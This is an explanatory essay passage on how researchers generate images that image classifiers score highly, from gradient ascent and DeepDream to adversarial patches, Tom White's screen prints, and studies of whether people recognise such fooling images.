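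Repeating the step moves the picture towards *p* = 2 and *q* = −1, where the penalty would rise by as much as any further gain in score. Without the penalty, the score would keep rising until the pixels reached their limits.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's raw score rather than its softmax confidence, because confidence can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. If a classifier gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, its confidence in the first is 66.5%. Lowering the other two scores by 3 raises that confidence to 97.6%, although the picture is no more like the first class. They also tried maximizing the confidence, but the pictures were less striking.

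*Feature Visualization* (2017) suggests that softmax may simply be harder to maximize. The formula for its gradient supports this, because it includes the class's current share as a factor. A class that starts at 0.1% gets a gradient only a thousandth as large as it would if the program maximized the logarithm of the share. Raw scores also have a drawback, because raising the score for a hartebeest tends to raise the score for an impala.

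### Why clearer pictures got lower confidence

Simonyan and colleagues had not reported how confident their classifier was in the pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and used gradient ascent to increase the softmax confidence, which would be 0.1% per class if spread evenly.

| Constraint | Confidence in the target class | Pictures |
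|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Shrink every pixel value by 1% at each step (weight decay) | 98.6% on average | More recognisable |
| Weaker decay, with blurring and smaller steps | Below 99% for many classes | Clearer in some cases |

Blurring the picture after every step will probably lower the confidence somewhat. Unconstrained gradient ascent can use any change that raises confidence, including faint patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Blurring removes most of those patterns, so the method has to rely on broader changes that people can see, and these may raise confidence less.

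The loss from weight decay was small, however, so a high confidence gives little indication of whether a picture is clear.

Part of the static comes from how convolutional networks process a picture. Many layers move their filters across it several pixels at a time, or merge neighbouring values, so some pixels count in more of the calculations than others. According to *Feature Visualization*, this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which each step adds to the picture.

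Nguyen and colleagues interpret a penalty as a hand-designed substitute for p(*x*), the probability of coming across a given picture, which AlexNet does not estimate. Using no penalty amounts to treating every possible picture as equally likely. Penalising squared pixel values amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average picture. This assumption describes photographs poorly, but it does make extreme colours unlikely.

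### What penalties can and cannot supply

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) combined several constraints. Weight decay kept a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture, blurring removed fine patterns, and a third operation targeted the faintest pixels. Each helped, but they worked better together. The researchers found good combinations by trying random settings.

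Decay and blurring work the same way for a fox as for a teacup, so the fox ears, dog faces and cup handles in Simonyan and colleagues' pictures must have come from the classifier.

It is less clear whether the classifier had learned what a whole fox looks like. A picture made for "bell pepper" often contains several scattered pieces of pepper. The classifier may have learned only the pieces. But the search could also have caused the scattering, because a program that adjusts pixels separately can add another shiny green patch much more easily than it can arrange the patches into one pepper.

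Some researchers got more coherent objects by starting from an average of real photographs of the class. This works partly because the average already contains information about where the object usually is, so the added coherence is weak evidence about the classifier.

The best early evidence that the content comes from the classifier is a mistake reported in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. This produced a recognisable banana, but their pictures of dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. A rule about neighbouring pixels cannot produce an arm. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm attached.

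### DeepDream and its dogs

DeepDream, the method that made the post famous, starts from a photograph and has no target class. A program chooses one layer of the network and changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responds to. According to *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019), the method maximises the squared activation (output) of all the units in the layer.

Squaring the activations creates a feedback loop. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so a unit with an activation of 3 influences the next step three times as much as an equally sensitive unit with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the next step makes it more birdlike, which raises those activations further. Early layers produce strokes and ornaments, and later layers produce animals and buildings.

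The program can also run repeatedly on its own output, zooming in a little each time. Small details grow, and new ones appear inside them.

The photograph influences where objects appear, with towers and pagodas along horizons, and birds and insects among leaves. The kinds of objects depend on what the network was trained on. A network trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, fills pictures with dogs, and Evans shows it turning meatballs into dog heads. One trained on photographs of places produces arches and windows instead. Mordvintsev and colleagues got buildings from a places network even when they started from noise, so a photograph was not essential.

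### The toaster sticker

A gradient-made pattern may work only in one exact position. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out to make a sticker that would cause a classifier to report a toaster wherever someone put it. Their program pasted the sticker into random photographs at random positions, angles and sizes, and raised the average result:

maximise the average of log p(toaster | photograph with the sticker added)

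In their demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The sticker also looks a bit like a toaster. Zhou and Firestone write that it "looks quite like a toaster", and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes its features as toaster-like. These researchers already knew it was meant to be a toaster, so their impressions show at most that the sticker is recognisable once labelled.

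The random angles and sizes probably explain much of the resemblance. A pattern that depends on exact pixels stops working when the sticker turns or shrinks, but a large shiny shape still works. The team also used five networks at once to make its most effective sticker, so patterns that exploit the quirks of a single network were less likely to emerge. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found a similar effect with perturbed images. When the researchers averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same photograph, they could see features that people easily recognise.

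Rotation and scaling contain no information about toasters, so the toaster features must have come from the networks. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well than the sticker, and the sticker kept much of its effect when the team disguised it as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign. This shows that the sticker's effectiveness doesn't come from looking like a toaster, and that the constraint allows a recognisable picture but doesn't require one.

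Brown and colleagues think the sticker works because classifiers learn from photographs that each have only one correct label, which rewards them for picking out the most conspicuous item. They add that people who notice such a sticker may "view it as a form of art".

### Searching only a generator's pictures

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) adjusted the input to a generator instead of adjusting pixels directly. The generator was a second network that turned a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations inside a near-copy of AlexNet. Gradient ascent changed the code until the classifier gave the generator's picture a high score.

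As with the weights of a CPPN, changing one number in the code changes many pixels in a coordinated way. The results were far more realistic than earlier ones, showing single table lamps and birds in natural colours. The researchers chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable the picture was.

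Unlike blurring, this constraint contains a lot of information about objects. A generator trained on photographs of lamps might produce a good picture of a lamp even if the classifier responds only to lampshades.

To test this, the researchers trained new classifiers on 2,000 classes, half ordinary and half made of altered photographs. They made the altered photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for one classifier, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring the images for a third. The same generator then produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurry objects for the altered classes, and mostly normal objects for the ordinary ones. So the generator does not force every picture to look like a good photograph.

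The researchers also asked why their images of school buses were often incomplete or off to one side. Only 2% of ImageNet's school bus photographs showed the whole bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. When they put the standard views in a separate class and retrained the classifier, the method produced an image of an entire bus with wheels and windows.

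They concluded that classifiers do learn the overall structure of objects, contrary to what three of them had suggested after seeing the yellow and black bars. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because AlexNet never had to make the distinctions that these classifiers did. A classifier that has to tell whole objects from shuffled ones must learn how the parts fit together, and one with separate classes for whole buses and other views must learn what a whole bus looks like. The experiments show that the generator can reveal structure a classifier has learned, but they don't show how much of the structure in the original pictures came from AlexNet.

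In a later case, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to look for pictures that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees with no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network still gave a caption that mentioned a bird. Here the generator did not fill in the missing object, and the picture exposed a real fault in the network.

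The pictures got worse when the researchers used the same generator with GoogLeNet, and worse again with ResNet, whose design differs more from AlexNet's. Either images were harder to optimize for those deeper networks, or some of the original quality had depended on how well the generator matched the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues later warned that a powerful generator can make it unclear whether a feature came from the generator or the classifier.

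### Changing the classifier instead

Robust training changes the classifier and keeps the picture search simple. For each training photograph, a program finds the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph. After enough training, faint patterns have little effect on the scores, so gradient ascent can raise a score only by making changes that people can see.

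In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate pictures without blurring or a generator. The classifier correctly classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs, fewer than the AlexNet copy of 2014, yet changing images to raise its scores produced recognisable animals and objects. The printed examples were random samples, which makes them better evidence than a hand-picked selection.

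The table compares their pictures with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet distance measures how far the pictures' statistics are from those of real photographs.

| ImageNet pictures | Inception Score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
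|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.9 | not given |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The robust classifier's better score on the first measure means little because, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge, its pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to get high confidence from other classifiers too. It is harder to get a good Fréchet distance this way, and BigGAN did far better on that measure, though neither measure tests what people recognise.

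The starting points also helped. The program began each picture with a random draw from a bell curve fitted to photographs of the target class, and it limited how far the picture could change from that draw. The draw could already contain the class's typical colours and rough layout, but it would rarely contain anything as specific as a dog's face, so the face probably came from the classifier.

The pictures also reflected the classifier's shortcuts. When the team used one version of robust training to teach a classifier to tell horses from zebras, it relied on the background instead of the animal, and the method did not produce meaningful zebras. In general, these pictures are good evidence of what a robust classifier has learned, but robust training changes what a network relies on, so they are not evidence that AlexNet had learned the same things.

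### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, returned to models without robust training and searched for pictures without a generator. They used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, and built each picture from layers of different resolutions, from a single coloured square up to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels:

picture = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all the layers, each enlarged to full size)

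The tanh function keeps every brightness between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers at the same time.

The layers make broad shapes grow much faster than static at first. Leaving out tanh and colour, suppose the gradient is +1 at each of the 50,176 pixels, meaning that a brighter picture would score higher. One number controls the whole coarsest layer, so its gradient is the sum, 50,176, while each pixel in the finest layer has a gradient of only 1. If the gradient instead alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, the sum for the coarsest layer is 0, and only the finest layers change.

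That is at most part of the explanation, and Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory. They also shifted the picture randomly, added noise and averaged over three CLIP models. In their example, adjusting pixels directly produced static. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models gave the picture some structure, but it was coherent only when they used layers as well. The full method took 100 steps, or a few seconds on one graphics card, and produced pictures of volcanic eruptions in Iceland and winter nights in Cambridge.

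A stack of grids contains no information about volcanoes, so the volcano must have come from CLIP. But people had to steer the search away from familiar shortcuts, which could produce images that scored well without depicting the subject. CLIP can match a caption to a picture of the caption's own words, so Fort and Whitaker gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep writing out of the pictures. They did the same with "multiple exposure" to prevent overlapping copies.

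Fort and Whitaker go further and suggest that all discriminative models have some latent ability to generate images. Their evidence comes mostly from CLIP models, some of which worked badly for no obvious reason. CLIP learned from captions, which describe far more than ImageNet's 1,000 labels do. The pictures look much better than the static of 2014, but the paper does not report testing whether people could name what they show.

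### Evans's argument about art

Evans used the earlier results to address an old question about people: whether making and understanding pictures takes an inborn talent for art or a learned visual language, or whether ordinary abilities such as recognising objects are enough. One test would be to raise a child without pictures. Two psychologists came close in the 1960s by letting their son see almost no pictures until he was 19 months old. He then recognised line drawings at once.

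An image classifier offers a version of this experiment, since it can learn from photographs without training on art. Evans argues that such networks can nevertheless produce art-like images. Gradient ascent exaggerates features, somewhat as a caricature does. Style transfer, a related method, redraws the content of one picture with the colours and textures of another. Evans calls the combination "Sensory Optimization": changing an object until it has a chosen effect on a visual system. The hypothesis has two parts:

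- Any system with human-level recognition that can do this can understand and create basic visual art.
- Humans can do it, by trial and error and general intelligence instead of gradients.

"Basic visual art" means roughly stylised, expressive depictions in a physical medium. Evans does not claim the method could match the full range of human art, and doubts it could communicate ideas or first-hand experience.

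The pictures of dumbbells with arms and dogs in meatballs give this argument some support, because they show that a network can learn a good deal about how things look just from sorting photographs. This was not guaranteed, since, as Evans points out, a network could tell zebras from horses by the stripes without being able to produce a zebra.

These pictures depended on more than object recognition. The whole animals that Evans shows come from a robustly trained network, with starting points fitted to photographs. Ordinary classifiers needed penalties or random shifts to produce pictures of objects. Researchers kept the constraints that made images look better to them, so human taste influenced the pictures even when nobody had trained the network on art.

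Evans could reply that human artists also work under constraints. Someone drawing with charcoal cannot set 150,000 colour values independently, so they could hardly make pictures like the static that gradient methods produced. This is a good reply to the complaint about penalties, which do little more than limit the possible pictures, as charcoal does. It is weaker for a generator that has learned from a million photographs.

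Another step in the argument is that a network able to create such images must also understand them. A high score does not prove this, because the static got high scores too. Evans notices this problem when discussing style transfer, and answers that people can also recognise the content of those pictures. The evidence is therefore human recognition, which Evans judges by looking at examples instead of testing viewers.

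Evans raises further objections. The pictures often lack coherence, with lopsided faces and randomly placed objects. Classifiers trained on ImageNet have no labels for sadness or beauty, so gradient ascent cannot be used to optimize for either. Photographs are already partway to art, since people frame and process them for other people to look at. The results also might not carry over to other kinds of network. Fort and Whitaker's pictures are partial evidence against this last objection, because their CLIP models are vision transformers, but a model trained on captioned pictures is a poor stand-in for someone who has never seen art.

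A proper test would need a network that had never encountered stylised pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet do not quite qualify, because the dataset includes some art and design, for example on jigsaw puzzles and book covers. Evans proposes training a network on something closer to what a person sees, such as shaky video from two viewpoints, and then checking whether it can still recognise and produce stylised pictures.

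## Tom White's ink prints for neural networks

Tom White, an artist who teaches design at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, makes screen prints that ImageNet classifiers label as everyday objects. Each print consists of flat lines and blobs in a few colours of ink. Evans cites them as further evidence that networks trained on photographs can recognise stylised pictures, since the prints often look like their subjects to people too.

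White began in late 2017 with *The Treachery of ImageNet*. The title plays on René Magritte's painting of a pipe captioned "This is not a pipe", as Vincent explains in *What algorithmic art can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2018). White used the name *Perception Engines* (2018) for both his drawing system and a series of prints of objects such as a cello and an electric fan. For *Synthetic Abstractions* (2018), he designed abstract prints that automated adult-content filters would flag.

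In August 2018 the Nature Morte gallery in New Delhi included White's prints in *Gradient Descent*, an exhibition of AI art that Vincent describes as the prints' first major gallery show. ISEA Archives' *Perception Engines* records a 2023 showing at Le Cube Garges in France, during a symposium on electronic art. CVPR Art's *CVPR 2024 Art Gallery* (2024) includes *Perception Engines: Actions* (2023), a newer set of seven screen prints on multicoloured canvases.

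### From random strokes to a print

White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, gives a short account of the drawing system, and interviews and reviews fill in some of the rest. It works roughly like this:

1. White picks a target class, such as "tick", and a drawing style, with some starting choices about colour and line thickness.
2. The program makes a random arrangement of curved lines and blobs.
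3. Several trained ImageNet classifiers score the drawing for the target class.
4. The program randomly changes the position, thickness or colour of the strokes, and the classifiers score the new version.
5. The program uses the scores to decide which way to change the drawing next, and repeats the cycle until the target class scores highly.
6. White turns the design into layers of ink, prints it, photographs the print and gives the photograph to classifiers, including some that took no part in the drawing.

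This method is closer to the evolution that produced the yellow and black bars than to gradient ascent. The program tries changes and checks the scores, so White can give it a different brush without working out how each brush setting affects the classifiers. But a single image can take days, and White admitted to Vincent that the process is "kind of tedious".

According to Vincent, White sets the starting parameters and rejects prints that he doesn't find aesthetically pleasing. The Future of Indeterminacy's exhibition text *Perception Engines* therefore goes too far in claiming that the system turns training photographs into a drawing "with no human intervention". White also knows what each print is meant to show. If he tends to prefer designs in which he can see the cello, some of the resemblance comes from his choices, and the paper doesn't report how many designs he threw away.

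ISEA Archives also lists a GAN, a type of image generator, among the materials. White describes no generator, and the classifiers were the only parts of his system that had learned anything from photographs. If he had used a GAN, the cello could have come from it instead of the classifiers.

### The tick print

The tick is the best-documented of the prints. White tested a photograph of it on 13 ImageNet networks, six that had scored the drawing while the program was making it and seven that had not. All 13 gave very high scores for "tick" (an even spread over the thousand classes would give 0.1%), and "tick" generally dominated each network's top five labels. Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, gives the number of networks used for the drawing as four, but White's own paper, published later that year, gives it as six.

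White then compared how strongly InceptionResNetV2, one of the seven held-out networks, responded to the print and to the 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set. The print got a stronger response than any of the photographs. If it had been no more tick-like to the network than a typical photograph, it would have ranked first about one time in 51.

This is an impressive result for an ink print, but the comparison somewhat favors the print, because the program had spent a long time raising its score and nobody had done the same for the photographs. White also describes prints that outscore every photograph as extreme cases, so the tick shouldn't be taken as typical of the series. The paper shows nine other prints, including a cabbage, an iron, a pair of binoculars and a jack-o'-lantern, and White calls them "generally recognizable" by ImageNet networks. He doesn't give a transfer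 rate for all of them, so they are difficult to compare with the evolved pictures that transferred between two AlexNets.

Evans's argument depends on the seven held-out networks. A high score from the six networks used for the drawing doesn't show much, since the program was searching for strokes that would produce one. The held-out networks had no influence on the strokes, but they were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so their agreement could come from something peculiar to ImageNet's ticks rather than from ticks in general.

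White tried to get around this with a different print. He trained classifiers on his own collection of photographs of eyes and faces, used them to make a drawing, and submitted it to Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose training data he didn't know. The service's labels included "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This is only one print, and because the service can return many labels, there is no simple chance level for comparison. Still, four related labels are unlikely to be a coincidence.

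Computer security researchers usually divide attacks on classifiers into white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the target network, and black-box attacks, where the attacker can only send it pictures and see its answers. White proposes a third kind, the "whiteboard attack", in which the attacker has no access to the target, which might not even exist yet. Years later, he had some evidence that such an attack could work on future networks. In an interview with the curator Anika Meier in *Synthetic Abstractions*, White says that some of the 2018 designs still triggered a Google filter after seven or eight years, though they had become less effective as the algorithms improved. He added that he didn't know how often Google had updated the filter, and it may still contain older components.

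### Why the strokes come to look like something

Static can easily raise a classifier's score, as the direct encoding and unconstrained gradient ascent both showed, but White's program can't draw it. Suppose a drawing has twenty curved strokes, and each needs six numbers for its position and bend, one for its thickness and three for its colour. The whole drawing is then set by 200 numbers, while AlexNet takes in roughly 155,000 colour values. Changing any one of the 200 alters a whole stroke. With so few strokes, the easiest way to raise the score for "cello" is probably to draw whatever most distinguishes cellos.

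Changes as faint as those in Szegedy and colleagues' altered photographs would probably not survive being printed and photographed. White mixes the ink in his studio, so the colours never quite match the file, and the lighting and camera angle alter the image further. White told Meier that before printing, he makes sure the digital image works under different lighting and from different angles, much as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster sticker. The prints often get a weaker response than the digital versions, but he said that all of them had worked.

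Using several classifiers keeps a search from relying on the quirks of any one of them. In an invented example, six networks score two drawings for "tick". The first drawing exploits a flaw in one network, which gives it 99%, while the other five each give it 1%. The second has a round body and some legs, and all six give it 60%. The first drawing averages about 17% and the second 60%, so a search that uses the average will drop the first.

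None of this guarantees that people can recognize what a picture shows. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures against three networks at once and still got high scores, and the toaster sticker worked even when disguised as tie-dye. The best counterexample is White's own *Synthetic Abstractions*, which came from the same approach, is also ink on paper, and triggers the software it was designed for. When people ask White what those pictures depict, he says he doesn't know.

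Perturbed images have to stay close to a photograph, whereas White's prints can be anything his strokes can make. Wyse explains the difference using the regions into which a classifier divides all possible pictures. A perturbed image lies just across the border from its correct class, while White's search moves far from any border, to places where there were no training examples. This is consistent with the prints' high scores, although Wyse doesn't measure any distances. Wyse's account also places the prints far from any border alongside the evolved fooling images, and whether a given print counts as a fooling image depends on what people see in it.

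Vincent describes the cello print as a cluster of straight parallel lines with curves on either side, which are easy to read as strings and a body once you know the subject. Behind them is another, more confusing shape, which White thinks is the cellist. ImageNet's photographs of cellos tend to include someone playing them, and nothing in the training requires a classifier to separate the instrument from the player. The dumbbells that came with arms attached were the same sort of error. White's explanation is plausible, and one could test it by training a classifier on cellos without players and seeing whether the shape disappears.

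Wyse quotes White as saying that the system expresses a network's "knowledge of global structure independent of surface features or textures". The claim about texture is fair, because flat ink has very little of it. It is a bit surprising that networks recognize such prints, since Geirhos and colleagues had found that ImageNet networks prefer texture. The claim about global structure needs more evidence, because a row of parallel lines is a local feature, and a network could respond to it anywhere on the page. Cutting a print into pieces and shuffling them would help settle the question, but White's paper doesn't report such a test.

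### What people see in the prints

Writers disagree about how recognisable the prints are. To Vincent they look like haphazard lines and blobs. FlowingData's *Algorithmic art shows what the machine sees* (2018) calls them "blobby and fuzzy". Hertzmann (2019), in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, calls them "barely-recognizable abstractions of real-world objects". Wyse writes that people can sometimes name the class, or can at least find the features responsible for it once they know what it is. Evans finds the prints more recognisable than the others do. These are all personal impressions, and most of the writers probably knew the prints' titles.

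White ran a small test, giving a four-question survey to twelve students unfamiliar with the research. Each question showed two drawings that the system had made for the same ImageNet class and asked which of four words fitted both: chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish. All twelve students answered every question correctly, whereas guessing would get 25% right.

Luck can't explain that, because even a student who worked out that each word belonged to one pair, then guessed, would match them all correctly only once in 24 attempts. The students must have seen something in the drawings that went with the words.

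But the students only had to choose from a list, like the people who ranked the evolved objects, and this list made the choice especially easy. A chicken, a tripod, a cabbage and a starfish have very little in common, so a rough resemblance would be enough to tell them apart. Anything with a few long straight lines is more likely to be the tripod than the cabbage. If the cabbage drawings were green, the colour alone might have been enough. Anyone who was sure of two or three pairs could get the rest by elimination. All twelve students also looked at the same eight drawings from four classes out of a thousand, which White had chosen.

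White concludes from the survey that people can "reliably predict a training label" from one of these drawings. But nobody asked the students to name the drawings unaided, so the survey doesn't contradict Vincent's impression that they look like lines and blobs.

### Shared abstractions or pictures only a machine can read

White interprets his results by comparing them to cartoons. The comics writer Scott McCloud described cartooning as "amplification through simplification", meaning that a drawing without the details of one particular face applies to more faces and makes a stronger impression. White sees the same process in the early cuneiform signs for a head, a bird and an ox, which began as simplified pictures. A classifier responding more strongly to the tick print than to 50 photographs of ticks would be an example of the same effect in a machine.

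White then argues that networks of different designs must have arrived at similar visual abstractions, because they give the same print the same label. People match the prints to the same labels, so they may have similar abstractions too. White is fairly careful about extending the claim to people, at least in places. A statement for the first series, AI Art Online's *The Treachery of ImageNet*, mentions forms shared across networks "and perhaps across humans as well".

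Results from the held-out networks give the first step decent support. The second is less certain because a person and a network can give the same answer for different reasons. In the cello print, a network might be responding to the parallel lines while a person recognises the curved outline. To test this, someone could erase parts of the print one at a time and see whether people and networks stop recognising the cello at the same point.

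Critics have mostly taken the opposite view, treating the gap between people and machines as the point of the work. *The politics of visual indeterminacy in abstract AI art*, published in the art and science journal *Leonardo* in 2023, argues that people will take White's images for abstract art and then have to confront the fact that image recognition systems find them "near-perfectly legible". It connects this gap to the power of automated systems, which already filter much of what people can see online. If those systems rely on features that people can't perceive, people can't easily tell what has been filtered out or object to it. The article warns that viewers may get used to seeing less and come to accept the systems' biases as normal.

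This is hard to reconcile, as a description of every print, with the twelve students who made no mistakes. It also makes the machines sound more reliable than they are, because prints often score lower than the digital designs and some designs have lost part of their effect. But the political argument requires only that software flags some pictures for reasons nobody can see, and *Synthetic Abstractions* includes such pictures.

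So the two readings fit different series. With some help, people can find the subject in the cello, the tick and the starfish, but *Synthetic Abstractions* has no subject to find. White seems comfortable with both readings. He told Meier that people and machines perceive objects sometimes in similar ways and sometimes in very different ones, and that the later series was about "extreme 'misalignment'". He uses a vision system to force himself to see objects afresh. One of his inspirations, the American painter Stuart Davis, did this in the 1920s by nailing an egg beater, an electric fan and a rubber glove to a table and drawing them day after day for a year.

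Hertzmann hypothesizes that pictures are interesting when they combine realistic visual cues that don't normally go together, which could explain the prints' appeal regardless of who is right about recognition. A blue apple, for example, has the shape and texture of an apple but not the colour. Raising a classifier's score puts some of an object's cues into a drawing without making it realistic, so the viewer sees a hint of a violin in what is obviously ink. Hertzmann suggests that some abstract expressionist painting may work similarly, with Jackson Pollock's drip paintings sharing certain overall statistics with natural scenes.

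Hertzmann supports the idea with examples and doesn't test it on viewers. The idea may still explain why a picture could do well with a gallery or a jury, as the evolved montage did in Wyoming, even if nobody there could name what was in it. Hertzmann adds that interest fades. DeepDream images lost their appeal within a year or two, once people had grown used to the dogs and eyeballs in them.

### *Atlas of Perception*

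In his more recent work, White looks inside the network instead of at its labels. In *Reprogramming Sensory Habits*, Elliott (2025) interviewed him about *Atlas of Perception*, a flower-shaped sculpture of screens that premiered in Nashville in June 2025 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. It shows animated pictures for about fifty visual "concepts" that White found in SigLIP, a Google model trained on pictures and text. He found them using interpretability methods, which break a trained network into smaller parts that people can study separately.

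White's one strict rule was that every picture in the piece had to activate the concept it represents when shown to SigLIP. This is the same kind of check as photographing a print and giving it back to the classifiers. The concepts come with numbers, not names, and White told Elliott that he makes up the nicknames afterwards so that he doesn't have to call something "Concept 1182". There is no equivalent check for viewers, because a nickname records what White saw, whereas the tick print had a correct answer that people could get right or wrong.

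The sculpture won one of the conference's AI Art Awards, which had more than 100 accepted works (CVPR, 2025). The gallery text, CVPR Art's *Atlas of Perception* (2025), asks whether everything people see might be built from "just a few hundred visual elements", as all other colours are made from three primaries. White draws the same comparison with red, green and blue. The colour claim is easy to test by mixing the three on a screen. Testing the idea for SigLIP's concepts would mean rebuilding a wide range of pictures from a few hundred of them, and then doing something similar for human vision.

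## Whether people can tell what the machine saw

The surveys by White and by Lehman's group were small. Zhou and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments, five of which used pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. They concluded that people can "decipher" such pictures. Dujmović and colleagues at the University of Bristol then reanalysed the answers and ran five experiments of their own. They found that agreement between people and the machine was weak and depended on the pictures and labels the researchers chose.

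Part of the dispute is over what "decipher" means. It could mean that people choose the classifier's label more often than chance, that they see the object, or that they rely on the same features as the classifier. For example, someone who has to label a round golden blob as a bagel or a pinwheel can choose bagel correctly just because bagels are golden. That beats chance, but the person may not see a bagel, and AlexNet may have responded to something other than the colour.

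### What Zhou and Firestone asked people to do

Zhou and Firestone told most of their participants about a machine that looks at pictures and names them, sometimes with surprising answers. The participants guessed what the machine had answered. The main set of pictures was 48 CPPN designs that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. Each experiment with evolved pictures had a new group of 200 people, and the researchers dropped anyone who quit early or typically answered in under a second.

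One group chose between AlexNet's label for each picture and a label taken at random from the other 47 pictures. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to prefer the random label for only three of the 48 pictures.

A random label is often easy to rule out, so another group chose between AlexNet's top two labels for each picture, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Two more groups saw all 48 labels at once. One guessed the machine's label, and the other answered the question "What is this?" In the experiment with static, people saw eight pictures at once and picked the one that best matched a label, with five photographs of the object to help them.

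The table gives two measures for each task, with the result expected from guessing in brackets. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated mean agreement, the average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label.

| Task | People above chance (guessing) | Mean agreement (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% (50%) | 74.2% (50%) |
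| AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% (50%) | 61.6% (50%) |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% (45%) | 10.1% (2.1%) |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% (45%) | 10.0% (2.1%) |
| Static, choose one of eight pictures | 81% (about 46%) | 29.0% (12.5%) |

The three remaining experiments used perturbed digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional models with misleading textures. Mean agreement in these experiments was between 5 and 23 percentage points above chance.

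### How 88% and 10% can describe the same answers

88% of people did better than chance, even though they agreed with the machine on only 10% of the pictures. Both figures are correct because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers.

Someone who guesses among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, whether they had two or 48, plus half of those with exactly one.

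The two measures can differ widely. If 100 people each agreed with the machine on two of 48 pictures, all of them would be above chance, but mean agreement would be only 4.2%. If 50 people instead agreed with it on every picture and the other 50 on none, only half would be above chance, but mean agreement would be 50%.

The real participants were much closer to the case where everyone gets a few matches. When they had to guess the machine's answer from 48 labels, they matched 4.9 pictures on average. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on half or more of the pictures.

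The share of people would also be surprisingly high if everyone guessed. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if the participants were blindfolded, about 26% would match two or more pictures by luck and 37% would match exactly one. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% gives 45%. So 88% is well above chance, but it is less remarkable than it looks to a reader who assumes that guessing would give a share near zero.

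Firestone defended the original measure as a reviewer of the Bristol paper, and the journal eLife published his exchange with Dujmović and colleagues. He wanted to test the 2014 paper's description of its pictures as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He compared this to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is wrong, even if most of them lose only a pound. Firestone reported that Nguyen had since written to say the phrase might have been an overstatement.

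The Bristol group replied that the 2014 paper had claimed only that such pictures can exist, and had noted that some of its pictures became recognisable once labelled. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had written of "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". That phrase is easy to misread, because the tendency to agree was nearly universal but only slight in the tasks with 48 labels.

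A third measure is the share of people who individually did too well for luck to be a likely explanation. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post using the published data, put this share at 81.2% when people chose between the machine's label and a random one, 31.3% when they chose between the machine's first and second choices, and 47.4% when they chose among 48 labels. At most 2.5% of people guessing at random would pass each test. The post is wrong that people bred the pictures on Picbreeder, but this error doesn't affect the calculations.

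The 47.4% figure is probably too low. The post's code includes people whom Zhou and Firestone excluded for answering too fast, and an early draft of the Bristol paper put the figure at 57.8%.

To pass the test on static, a person had to match at least five of eight pictures, which about one person in 800 would do by guessing. The post found that 8.4% of people passed, far more than luck would produce, though it called so low a rate "exceptionally troubling".

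The post argues more convincingly that people may have improved during the static experiment by elimination, since the same eight pictures were on screen every time and people could rule out the ones they had already used. Average accuracy rose from about a quarter at the start to a bit over a third at the end, which Zhou and Firestone saw as a sign that people learn with practice. Elimination could explain the rise, but not why people started at about twice the 12.5% expected from guessing.

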